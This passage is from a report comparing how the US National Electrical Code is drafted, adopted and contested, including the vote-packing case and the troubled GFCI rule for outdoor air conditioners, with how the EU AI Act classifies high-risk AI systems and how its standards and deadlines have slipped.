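| 2017 | 5 | 3 |
| 2008 | 2 | 2 |

Neither column adds up to fifty, because some states leave adoption to local governments, and the classification is sometimes arguable. BHS puts Kansas on the 2008 edition, but the state adopted it only for state-owned buildings. Indiana uses the 2008 edition for commercial buildings and the 2017 edition for houses. Still, at the time of the BHS count, about twenty states were using an edition at least two behind the newest. EC&M's *Unpacking Key Revisions to the 2026 NEC* (2025) quotes an NFPA count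 that ten states were moving to the 2023 edition in October 2025, when the 2026 edition was already out.

The 2026 edition took effect early in Maine, on 1 July 2026. Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington Updates Electrical Safety Code and Workplace Accommodation Rules* (2026) reports that Washington State will adopt it on 31 December 2026. That is sixteen months after the NFPA issued it and well over three years after public input closed. An AI provider may replace its model several times in that period. A state could save some of the time by enacting "the latest edition" in advance, but American courts have often objected because this lets a private body change the law without another vote.

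A local review can catch problems that the panels missed, but it takes a lot of work. The Minnesota Board of Electricity's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe a six-member committee, including electricians, an engineer and an inspector, that went line by line through a list of the significant changes. The list had boxes to tick if a change raised a concern or needed a cost analysis. The committee met for three hours in its first session and did not finish the list. Minnesota's labour department also contributed to the drafting of the 2026 edition by sending the NFPA about forty public inputs, and the panels accepted many of them.

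Lobbyists also seek changes at this stage. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) publishes draft amendments to the 2023 edition for states to adopt. One would again allow GFCI-protected sockets within three feet of a bathtub or shower. Builders who lose an argument at the NFPA can therefore try again in each state, and the list of protected places may differ between states.

### Packing the vote

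Manufacturers know the products best, but they also profit from selling them. The best-documented abuse of the code process occurred at the NFPA's 1980 annual meeting. A panel had approved a proposal to permit plastic conduit, the tubing that protects a building's wires, as an alternative to steel, and the proposal needed only the members' vote.

Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest American maker of steel conduit, joined other steel interests in recruiting 230 people to become NFPA members and vote against the proposal. The group spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' memberships and attendance. Allied alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke in the debate, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The NFPA's board let the result stand because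 the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them.

Indian Head, which made the plastic conduit, sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that, because states routinely enact the NEC, it had only been trying to influence legislation, which the law protects. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the US Supreme Court rejected this defence. A company may petition a legislature to shut out a rival, but it does not have the same immunity when it votes in a private body whose decision itself harms the rival in the market.

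The NFPA now requires 180 days of membership before a member may vote, and the panel must confirm most changes that the floor makes. These rules make a repeat harder but still possible, because a motion to restore the old text needs only a majority of the members present. Restoring the old text would have given the steel group what it wanted, which was to keep a new product out. The meetings are not large. A 2026 vote on another NFPA code ended 128 to 73, according to NFPA (2026), so 230 recruits would have outnumbered everyone who voted.

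Commercial interests also enter technical disputes in which no one breaks a rule. One participant in a recent argument over copper-clad aluminium wire complained in *High drama at the NFPA. 14 AWG Copper Clad Aluminum Conductors* that "Each side's argument lined up exactly with their pocketbooks". He wanted an impartial laboratory to run a test. The NFPA argues in its defence that interests check each other on a balanced panel and that it publishes each member's vote and any comment. Publication is the stronger protection, since a cap on each category's seats cannot stop members of different categories from favouring the same customer or employer.

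An AI code would need to guard against the commercial interests of firms that sell monitoring software or approval screens, as well as those of the companies that build models. Such firms would profit from any rule requiring their products, much as breaker makers profit from rules on breakers. The bodies that write technical standards for the EU AI Act also have to decide who takes part in drafting them.

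### Who pays for arc-fault breakers

An arc-fault circuit interrupter (AFCI) is a device, usually a breaker, that detects the electrical pattern of sparking in a damaged wire and cuts the power before a fire starts. The 1999 edition of the NEC first required AFCI protection for bedroom sockets, starting in 2002. The 2008 edition extended the requirement to most living areas, and the 2014 edition added kitchens and laundry areas.

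Home builders object to the price of arc-fault circuit interrupters (AFCIs). Suppose an AFCI costs $40 more than an ordinary breaker and a new house needs fifteen. Builders would pay $600 more per house, or $600 million a year if they built a million houses. They also argue that the money is spent on the wrong homes, because old wiring causes most wiring fires and the rule applies mainly to new construction. Some states have deleted or narrowed the requirement.

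Supporters reply that the wiring in new houses will also age. A breaker installed during construction costs far less than one added forty years later, and a buyer cannot see the risk inside a wall. This answers the complaint about new houses only if the breaker still works decades later and the owner does not replace it after repeated false trips. It also does not settle whether extending the requirement to each additional room is worth the money.

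Breaker makers sell more when the code requires more breakers. For the 2026 edition, Schneider Electric and Siemens, the latter together with the breaker makers' association, filed four of the certified motions on the section about AFCIs in homes, though they may have been right on the merits. Home builders save money on every device that the code omits.

NFPA procedure requires a technical reason for a change but not an estimate of its cost. As a result, much of the debate about money takes place in the states, where committees such as Minnesota's have less time and fewer specialists. An AI code could require the estimate from the start. For a rule that a nurse must approve each triage ranking, the estimate would include the time nurses lose with patients as well as the price of the software.

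### Law in a private text

The NFPA owns the copyright in the NEC and sells copies of it. Builders, tenants and defendants may need to consult the text, and critics object that nobody should have to pay to read the law. The NFPA answers that sales fund the staff and meetings needed to produce a code that governments would otherwise have to write themselves. It also lets people read the code free online, and Minnesota's board links to the free version next to the link for buying a copy.

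American courts have partly sided with the critics. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a man could post the building codes of two Texas towns online because the towns had made them law, even though a private body had written them. The NFPA and two other standards bodies later sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that posts standards for free. In 2023, another appeals court ruled that non-commercial posting of standards that governments had incorporated into law was fair use, but it left the copyright in place.

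Free access to the code's text is not quite enough to let the public take part in debate about it. When Minnesota's committee reviewed the 2026 edition in public, it worked from slides by the electrical inspectors' association that could not yet be released to the public because of copyright and unfinished edits. A state that enacted an AI code could avoid this problem by paying for the drafting and publishing both the text and the explanations, but it would forgo the kind of sales income that supports the NFPA's panels.

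## A safeguard that failed in the field: ground-fault protection for outdoor air conditioners

The 2020 edition of the NEC added Section 210.8(F), which required ground-fault protection for outdoor air conditioners at homes. The rule had gone through the full drafting procedure. Within months of the first states adopting it, new air conditioners were losing power in hot weather even though nothing dangerous had happened. The NFPA and the states have been trying to fix the rule ever since.

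### One death and a new rule

The case behind the rule is the death of a 12-year-old boy on 3 August 2007. He jumped over a fence and landed on an outdoor air-conditioning unit whose metal casing had become live through a fault. He touched the casing and the fence at the same time and was electrocuted. Eaton's *210.8(F) GFCI Protection for Outdoor Outlets*, a leaflet from a company that makes GFCIs, argues that a GFCI would have saved him. That is very likely right, because the current left the circuit through his body and the fence. The leaflet puts the extra cost at $55 a house, the difference between a $12 breaker and a $67 one.

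Earlier editions had required GFCIs for outdoor sockets, but central air conditioners are usually wired in directly. Hofkin explains that the new rule covered "outlets", so it also applied to hard-wired equipment. It was limited to single-phase circuits of up to 50 amperes and 150 volts to ground. Most American home air conditioners run on 240 volts, but each of their two live wires is 120 volts from ground, so they fall within the voltage limit.

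Jeff Sargent, an electrical specialist on the NFPA's staff, defended the rule in EC&M's *Heat Concerns Trip Up New GFCI Requirement in 2020 NEC* (2021). He said outdoor units are exposed to the weather and may never be checked for electrical safety again after installation. He compared the GFCI to a car's airbag.

### Trips in hot weather

One of the first reports of the problem came from Shelby County, Alabama. In September 2020 its chief electrical inspector, Donald Cook, asked the NFPA for a tentative interim amendment (TIA) to postpone the rule until January 2023. He reported GFCIs tripping at random on ductless "mini-split" units, and possibly on other equipment with variable-speed compressors. Cook, who was on the NFPA's board, supported the purpose of the rule but could find no way to give homeowners both ground-fault protection and air conditioning. The NFPA rejected his amendment.

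Minnesota began enforcing the rule on 5 April 2021 and soon had many cases of its own. Its inspectors' only remedy was to let electricians install an ordinary breaker without ground-fault protection, according to a state submission quoted in NFPA's *TIA Log No. 1924*.

The commission that regulates electricians in Texas held a hearing on 18 May 2021. The state's chief electrical inspector, Jerry Daniel, called himself a strong proponent of GFCIs but said "we jumped the gun" and should have collected more test data. Commissioner Tom Butler proposed suspending the rule, though he was "quite scared" of the choice between the "risk of electrocuting a Texan" and "the risk of a Texan dying of too much heat". The commission suspended enforcement for at least 120 days. Massachusetts, the first state to adopt the 2020 edition, left the requirement out. EC&M reported that by June 2021, about half of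 the 11 states that had adopted the edition were unwilling to enforce the rule as written.

False trips can also lead people to bypass the safeguard. Jim Rogers, who runs an inspection agency in Massachusetts and favours wider use of GFCIs, worried that contractors would find their own ways around the device to keep customers' air conditioners running. A household with a bypassed GFCI may be worse off than one with an ordinary breaker, because the next electrician may assume that the protection works.

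### Why one GFCI trips and another does not

An older air conditioner runs its compressor at one speed and switches it on and off, while a variable-speed unit saves energy by slowing the compressor down instead. Its inverter, the circuit that controls the speed, switches the current on and off thousands of times a second, which produces currents at frequencies far above the 60 hertz (cycles per second) of the American supply.

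Some of this current leaves the circuit even in a healthy machine. Filters against radio interference connect the supply wires to the grounded casing through capacitors, components that pass more current as the frequency rises:

I = 2πfCV

Here I is the current, f the frequency, C the capacitance and V the voltage. A filter with a capacitance of 10 nanofarads leaks about 0.45 mA at 60 hertz and 120 volts, far too little to trip a GFCI. At 6,000 hertz, only 12 volts of electrical noise drives ten times as much current through the filter, about 4.5 mA. A Class A GFCI may trip, but need not, on a 60-hertz leak of that size. The current returns harmlessly along the ground wire, but the imbalance in the GFCI is the same as if it had flowed through a person.

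While UL 943 had no test for high-frequency leakage, manufacturers could design GFCIs that largely ignored it or GFCIs that reacted to it, and both could pass. The Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), which represents air conditioner makers, has been testing air conditioners with GFCIs alongside the Electric Power Research Institute. Some compliant GFCIs tripped at a small high-frequency current, while others stayed on at a much larger one. Leakage can also rise briefly at start-up, so an air conditioner that runs steadily may still trip its breaker the next time it starts.

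The tests also revealed a design problem in an air conditioner. Its contactor, the heavy switch that starts the unit, disconnected only one of the two wires feeding the inverter. The half-connected filter then acted as a transformer and drove ordinary 60-hertz current to ground, with a large spike when the switch closed. Changing one component solved the problem. In a case like this, the GFCI is responding to the kind of current it was built to detect, and it is up to the manufacturer to fix the air conditioner.

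AHRI published these preliminary findings to support a request for more time. At high frequencies, the test equipment let some 60-hertz current through, so the testers could not be sure which current had caused a trip. Still, the basic finding agrees with Jiang's earlier tests on refrigerators.

### Requests for delay and a new test

The table lists the main attempts to delay the rule for cooling equipment. Its details come from EC&M's article, EC&M's *NFPA Makes Ruling on Three TIAs Related to Sec. 210.8(F) of 2020* (2021), ACCA's *Codes and Standards*, a later ACCA statement, NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment* (2022) and AHRI's proposal.

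| Year | Request | Delay sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cook's TIA | To January 2023 | Rejected |
| 2021 | TIAs 1564 and 1589 | For all cooling equipment | Failed at ballot; appeals denied |
| 2021 | TIA 1593, from Minnesota's labour department | For variable-speed equipment only | Issued |
| 2022 | TIA 23-3, from a task group | For all listed equipment, to 1 September 2026 | Issued |
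| 2023–24 | Public Input 3619 | Beyond September 2026 | Rejected by the panel |
| 2025 | Appeal by ACCA, the contractors' association | To September 2029 | Denied |
| 2026 | TIA 1924, from AHRI | To September 2028 | Comments closed on 9 September 2026 |

The Standards Council set up the task group in August 2021, with makers of both GFCIs and air conditioners, because appellants complained that TIA 1593 was too narrow. A year later, the group's amendment exempted all listed heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) equipment for four years. The contractors, who had filed appeals along with manufacturers and large builders, announced the result in a blog post, ACCA's *We Win!!*. The task group warned that the exemption's end date might need to be reconsidered if the products were still incompatible. Montana Building Codes Program (2022) let installers use the exception within weeks,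 although the state had not yet adopted the edition that contained it.

Three of the four years passed before GFCI makers had a published high-frequency test to design for, Supplement SB to UL 943, issued in August 2025. According to Hofkin, a GFCI that passes gets a high-frequency rating, which is meant to make it compatible with appliances that have passed a corresponding test in UL 101, a standard on leakage from appliances. Air conditioners, however, follow a different standard, UL 60335-2-40, and AHRI points out that the standard's current edition, from 2022, does not deal with high-frequency GFCIs.

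The 2026 NEC also offered a way to comply without the new rating. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *NEC 2026 Adoption Review Committee Change Summary* (2025) lists an exception, with no expiry date, that allows HVAC equipment to use a Class C GFCI, a special-purpose device that tolerates more leakage current. The same edition raised the rule's limit from 50 to 60 amperes, which extended the rule to larger units.

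### The deadline of 1 September 2026

While the panel was drafting the 2026 edition, speakers for ACCA and for the makers of household appliances each had ten minutes to oppose expanding the GFCI rules (NFPA, 2024). But the panel refused to move the date for air conditioners. According to AHRI, the only reason it gave was "to help drive urgency in resolving the problem of incompatibility".

AHRI fairly objects that urgency is not a technical justification, which anyone proposing a change must supply. The deadline may still have helped. AHRI reports progress between the two industries and now asks for 2028 instead of 2029, whereas a permanent exemption would have given its members little reason to redesign anything. But the panel's approach has a weakness, because the people who lose their cooling when a deadline fails don't design the products.

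*NFPA Could Allow More Time for Outdoor GFCIs* (Laezman, 2026) attributes the 2028 proposal to the NFPA, but the request came from AHRI, and the NFPA had only published it for comment. Contractors backed the request. ACCA (2026) called for more laboratory work and field trials. Wes Davis of ACCA said in Contracting Business' *The HVAC GFCI Clock Is Ticking* that only a UL laboratory had shown that the new devices perform as expected.

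But Hofkin, whose employer tests and lists GFCIs, wrote that high-frequency models were "now coming to market". Home builders did not dispute this but doubted they could buy enough of them. NAHB's *Sept. 1 Deadline Looms for Code Changes on Outdoor Outlets, GFCIs* adds that some manufacturers did not expect to have Class C devices for homes until after the deadline. Both accounts can be true, since a product may be on sale without being in stock everywhere or proven in use.

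The dispute continued in the states. AHRI claims that 25 states have deleted the rule, exempted HVAC equipment or removed the expiry date from the exception. NAHB, which also wants the rule relaxed, counts at least 19 that have amended, delayed or limited it, plus eight that use editions from before 2020. NAHB's count leaves at most 23 states where the rule could apply unamended. NEMA, which represents electrical equipment makers, asked Florida officials to reconsider an amendment that it said would weaken a minimum safety requirement and conflict with the state's fire code.

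The exception expired on 1 September, eight days before comments on AHRI's request closed. It is unclear whether the Standards Council has since extended it. In states that had adopted the 2023 text unamended, the expiry also affected existing homes. That text requires a GFCI when the owner replaces equipment, so a family whose air conditioner broke down that week could also need a new kind of breaker.

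### Writing rules that allow for false alarms

A field trial before the 2020 edition, like UL's in the 1970s but with a hundred new air conditioners and several brands of GFCI, would probably have exposed the problem in little more than one summer. A laboratory testing an AI safeguard such as the triage approval screen would have to test it with the AI systems that hospitals use, and repeat the test when a provider replaces its model.

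The harm from a false alarm also depends on the setting. In a bathroom, it interrupts someone's hair dryer, but in a heatwave it can leave a frail person without cooling until somebody resets the breaker. NAHB notes that in much of the southern United States the breaker panel is outside the house. A drafter could also use the questions in NFPA 99 about what happens to a patient when a system stops to assess interruptions caused by the safeguard itself, such as a filter blocking a legitimate drug order.

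Very small risks matter here because the accidents that the safeguard prevents are also rare. Suppose that GFCIs on ten million air conditioners would prevent two electrocutions a year, and that each device trips falsely once a year. One heat death for every five million false trips would then cancel the benefit. The real figures may be quite different, but neither side gives them. Eaton's leaflet describes one death, and AHRI's proposal gives no count of false trips or of people harmed by heat.

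An expiry date prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent, but the 2022 date was a guess about how long the engineering would take. The drafters could have made the exception expire a set time after the test was published. Three years from publication in August 2025 would have been August 2028, almost exactly when AHRI now wants the exception to end. Manufacturers might then have had a reason to delay the test, so the rule would also have needed a final date.

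Local opt-outs restored people's cooling faster than the national procedure did. Texas acted within a year of Cook's first request, while the NFPA took nearly two years to exempt all the affected equipment. But a state that deletes the rule or the expiry date also removes the pressure to fix the products. An AI code could let a local health authority suspend a faulty approval screen for a few months, provided it reports the failures to the code's drafters and nurses check the queue by hand in the meantime.

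## How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems by use

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few practices outright. High-risk systems must meet the Act's full set of safety requirements. For chatbots and some other systems, the Act requires only transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. It requires almost nothing of most other systems. General-purpose models have separate rules.

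The AI Act classifies a system by its "intended purpose", which the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, an annotated copy of the rule on classification, includes this definition. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the provider must describe the purpose clearly and unambiguously, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). Unlike an electrician, who can stand in a room and recognise it as a bathroom by its plumbing, the provider classifies a use that it expects, often in premises it will never see.

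### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route is for products. Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices and the ATEX directive on equipment for explosive atmospheres. An AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product that one of these laws covers or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product against the legal requirements. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

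An AI system that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, while one that sends lifts to busy floors to shorten the wait normally is not. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, makes this distinction explicit. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency are not safety components, but any system whose failure would endanger health or safety is one. If a fault in the dispatching software could move a lift while its doors were open, the provider could not avoid the high-risk class by calling the software an optimiser.

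The second route is for uses. Annex III lists eight areas and names particular uses within each.

| Area | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by their faces |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety functions in running a water supply |
| Education and training | Scoring exams |
| Employment | Filtering job applications |
| Essential services | Rating loan applicants; triage of emergency patients |
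| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable a piece of evidence is |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum claims |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge research facts and law |

The hospital's triage system is therefore a candidate for the high-risk class, but a chatbot that tells the same hospital's visitors where to park is not. Classification depends on the activity and the people it affects more than on the building. The biometrics entry in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, a copy of the list, excludes systems that only verify that a person is who they claim to be. It therefore covers a camera that picks a stranger out of a crowd but not a face scanner that opens a staff door.

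### An exemption that providers apply themselves

A system with a use listed in Annex III is not always high-risk. Under Article 6(3), the provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. At least one of four conditions must also hold. The examples in the table follow those in the Act's preamble.

| Condition | Example |
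|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Spotting duplicate applications |
| It improves work that a person has already finished | Polishing the wording of a letter |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review | Flagging a teacher's unusual marks after grading |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating documents before an official reads them |

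The exemption does not apply to listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, health, reliability or similar traits. Most systems that score or rank individuals do this.

A provider that uses the exemption must write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to a national authority on request. Nobody has to approve the assessment first. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, and the EU's data protection authorities objected. The final amendment kept the requirement but shortened the entry, dropping the provider's summary of its reasons. A rejected job applicant could therefore learn which condition the provider relied on, but would need an authority to obtain the provider's reasons.

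Like a petrol station owner drawing hazardous zones, the provider saves money by choosing the lower grade, but its choice is harder to check than the owner's. An authority that doubts an Article 6(3) assessment would have to examine how the software behaves and how customers rely on it, and it may not know which registered systems to examine.

### Classifying a CV-screening tool

Suppose a software firm builds a tool on another company's general-purpose model. The tool reads CVs and ranks the applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it to hire cashiers. The firm would classify it in five steps:

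1. Is it an AI system? Yes, because it infers from the CVs how to produce a ranking.
2. Does the Act ban it? No, although a feature that read applicants' emotions in video interviews could fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work.
3. Is it a product, or a safety component of one, under the laws in Annex I? No.
4. Does Annex III list the use? Yes, the employment area covers filtering applications and evaluating candidates.
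5. Does the exemption apply? No, because the tool evaluates people from their personal data, which is profiling.

The tool is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision. A tool that only converted CVs to a common layout might qualify for the exemption because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the firm later added a "match score" in a software update, that tool would start profiling applicants and lose the exemption.

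The software firm is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. The supermarket must therefore follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. The company behind the general-purpose model is a supplier. Under the amended Article 25, the supplier and the software firm must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs to comply.

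*EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. The last case matters most for general-purpose products. If the supermarket's personnel department set up its office chatbot to rank applicants, it would probably have changed the chatbot's intended purpose. The supermarket would then have to meet all of a provider's obligations, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

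The chatbot's original provider would normally have to help by handing over documentation and explaining known failures. But the amendment releases the provider from this duty if it has "clearly specified" that customers may not change the system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the supermarket with duties it has no practical way to fulfil. This effectively bans the use, which may be reasonable if the supermarket's staff know about it. A manager who pastes twenty CVs into the chatbot one afternoon probably won't have read the terms, and it is debatable whether such brief use changes the system's intended purpose.

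Agents make it harder to tell which systems are high-risk, because they can combine several steps that each look harmless into one hiring decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk class to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

### How often the answer is unclear

The CV tool is easy to classify, but many systems are not. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 AI systems that companies use in functions such as personnel, finance and customer service. It judged 18 per cent high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40 per cent, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample was between 18 and 58 per cent. Most of the undecided cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety.

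For *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues had computer scientists and lawyers classify AI products and projects from a German online directory. They found that the Act would regulate about 30 per cent of these products and projects, but that it was often unclear whether a particular provision applied. In a 2022 appliedAI survey of 113 European AI start-ups, a third expected to be in the high-risk class, while the Commission had estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be.

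None of these samples was representative, and all three studies used drafts of the law. The final text settled some questions and raised others, such as how much influence on a decision counts as "material". Still, experts with time to think were unsure about 40 per cent of cases, which is a lot. Electrical officials also argue about definitions, but electricians would have trouble using their code if they couldn't tell whether 40 per cent of rooms counted as bathrooms.

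The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines and a list of worked examples by 2 February 2026. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that it missed that date and published a draft on 19 May. The draft has one part on general principles and one on each of the two routes. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, notes that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026.

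Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, since the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists uniform application of the rules among their purposes. A provider who disagreed with the guidelines would need to document a well-argued case.

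### The same requirements for every listed use

Articles 8 to 15 apply to high-risk systems. The provider must run a risk-management process, use suitable training and test data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give deployers usable instructions. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and so that it is appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks.

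These requirements are the same for the CV tool, the triage system and the software that runs a water supply. Annex III lists uses much as the NEC lists places. The main difference is that the Act does not pair each use with a particular safeguard, but leaves the provider to work out what is needed. Article 14, for example, requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For triage, a provider might decide that a nurse should confirm each ranking, while the water company's supplier might choose an alarm and a stop button.

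An inspector who visits the hospital therefore has no particular device to look for. If the provider had decided that a weekly review of fifty rankings was enough, the inspector would have to show on medical and statistical grounds that it was inadequate, whereas a bathroom inspector only has to find that the GFCI is missing.

Under the Act's approach, a provider can replace a failed safeguard without the years of waiting that followed the NEC's rule on outdoor air conditioners. The approach also covers systems that nobody had thought of when the Commission drafted the Act in 2021. The disadvantage is that thousands of providers must each work out a particular safeguard from general principles, and small firms get no specific instructions to follow.

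Technical standards could supply the missing instructions, but the first one, EN 18286, does not. The standard, which CEN-CENELEC presents in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), sets out how a provider should organise its quality management and is not specific to any sector. It is more like a licensing rule for electrical contractors than the product standard for GFCIs.

The rules for products may become more varied. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where parts of the common set need not apply because existing product laws give equal protection. The amendment also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which lists laws whose products are largely outside the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These rules will cover makers of industrial robots, but they must reflect the same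 general requirements and need not name any particular safeguard.

### Rules that do depend on place or use

A few provisions resemble an electrical code more closely. Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In most other places the same technology is high-risk but legal. If the supermarket met the requirements and complied with data protection law, it could use a camera to gauge whether customers are annoyed by the queue, but not to gauge the cashier's mood. The rule depends on whose face the software reads, even when the product and the room are the same.

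The limits on live face recognition have the clearest link to place, because they apply to police use in publicly accessible spaces, such as streets and stations. The Act bans this use except for three aims: finding particular victims or missing persons, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, national law must permit the use, and a court or independent administrative authority must authorise it beforehand. In an emergency, the police may start at once but must request authorisation within 24 hours. In the NEC's form, the rule is that if police identify people live in a public space, permission from a judge or independent authority must be present. A laboratory can't test this safeguard, but anyone can check whether the permission exists.

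Article 14(5) comes closest to naming a safeguard in the electrical sense. When a remote biometric identification system reports a match, nobody may act on it until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The system's logs must record who they were. An inspector could check the logs for both names, but could not tell from them whether the second person had studied the photograph or merely clicked. A broad exception allows EU or national law to waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where two checks would be disproportionate, and these are the uses in which a false match can do the most harm.

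Biometrics is also the only area of Annex III where the Act may require an outside body to assess a system before sale. In the other seven areas, the provider assesses its own system, unless the system is also part of a product that needs outside assessment.

Some deployers must assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and must notify the authority of the results. This duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for the assessment in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. As with the ATEX explosion protection document, the party that knows the place of use describes its risks.

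The newest ban works differently because a product's legality can depend on its safeguards. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual material involving children. A general image generator that could foreseeably produce such material is still legal if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble mentions refusal training, output filters and abuse detection as possibilities but makes none of them compulsory, leaving the choice to the provider.

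### Adding a use to the list

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III, or change or remove one, without a new law. An added use must belong to one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Once the Commission adopts a change, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and may extend the period by three more.

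The Commission could, for example, add home insurance pricing alongside life and health insurance pricing if it found a comparable risk. AI companions for lonely teenagers fit none of the eight areas, so only the Parliament and the Council could add them, through an ordinary amendment.

The Commission can also revise the conditions for the exemption. It may add or change a condition if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that doing so is necessary to protect people. No revision may lower the overall level of protection.

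The Act requires the Commission to review Annex III every year, which on paper is quicker than the NEC's three-year cycle. The process is less open, however, because the Commission alone decides whether to start an amendment. A nurse or job applicant with a good case for a change has no right under the Act to the kind of written answer that the NFPA's panels must give.

### Late standards

The EU relies on private bodies for the technical detail, much as the NEC relies on UL. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards for the Act in a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A provider who follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. One publication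 is enough for the whole EU, whereas the NEC has to be adopted state by state, which is slow.

Drafting the standards has been the slow part. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed that deadline, then missed the new deadline of August 2025 that the Commission set in June. The August deadline was never very realistic, because the standards bodies had already said in April that the work would probably continue into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*).

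The work was difficult partly because it began before the law was finished. The European Commission noted in the updated version that the 2023 request concerned its proposal for the Act. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, participation and governance. He thinks these disputes reflect a real conflict between meeting the law's timetable and producing sound standards that most participants can accept.

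In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the end of 2026. The Commission again pressed for the "long-overdue" texts at the committee's Copenhagen meeting in November, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

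A small group writes faster, but outsiders have less chance to see who is shaping the text. A complainant had already asked the Commission about the openness of CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to improve transparency.

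CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 12 July 2026. It became the first harmonised standard under the Act on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The others were still in development that month.

### Postponing the requirements

By then lawmakers had postponed the requirements themselves. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Official Journal of the European Union, the authoritative record, dates the Parliament's position to 16 June 2026, the Council's decision to 29 June and the regulation itself to 8 July, though European Parliament Research says the Parliament and the Council adopted it on 29 May. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the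 original deadline for Annex III systems.

The requirements for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for Annex I products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the regulation, the dates were moved because the standards and the national supervisory authorities were not ready on time.

The amendment also clarified which systems are exempt from the new requirements. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Electrical codes also exempt existing installations, but a new house must follow the code in force when it is built. Under the AI Act, a company that first buys a CV tool in 2029 could still be outside the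 requirements if the provider launched the tool in 2027 and has not changed its design. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, and a new underlying model may well count as a significant change, but the rule still gives providers a reason to keep an outdated model in service.

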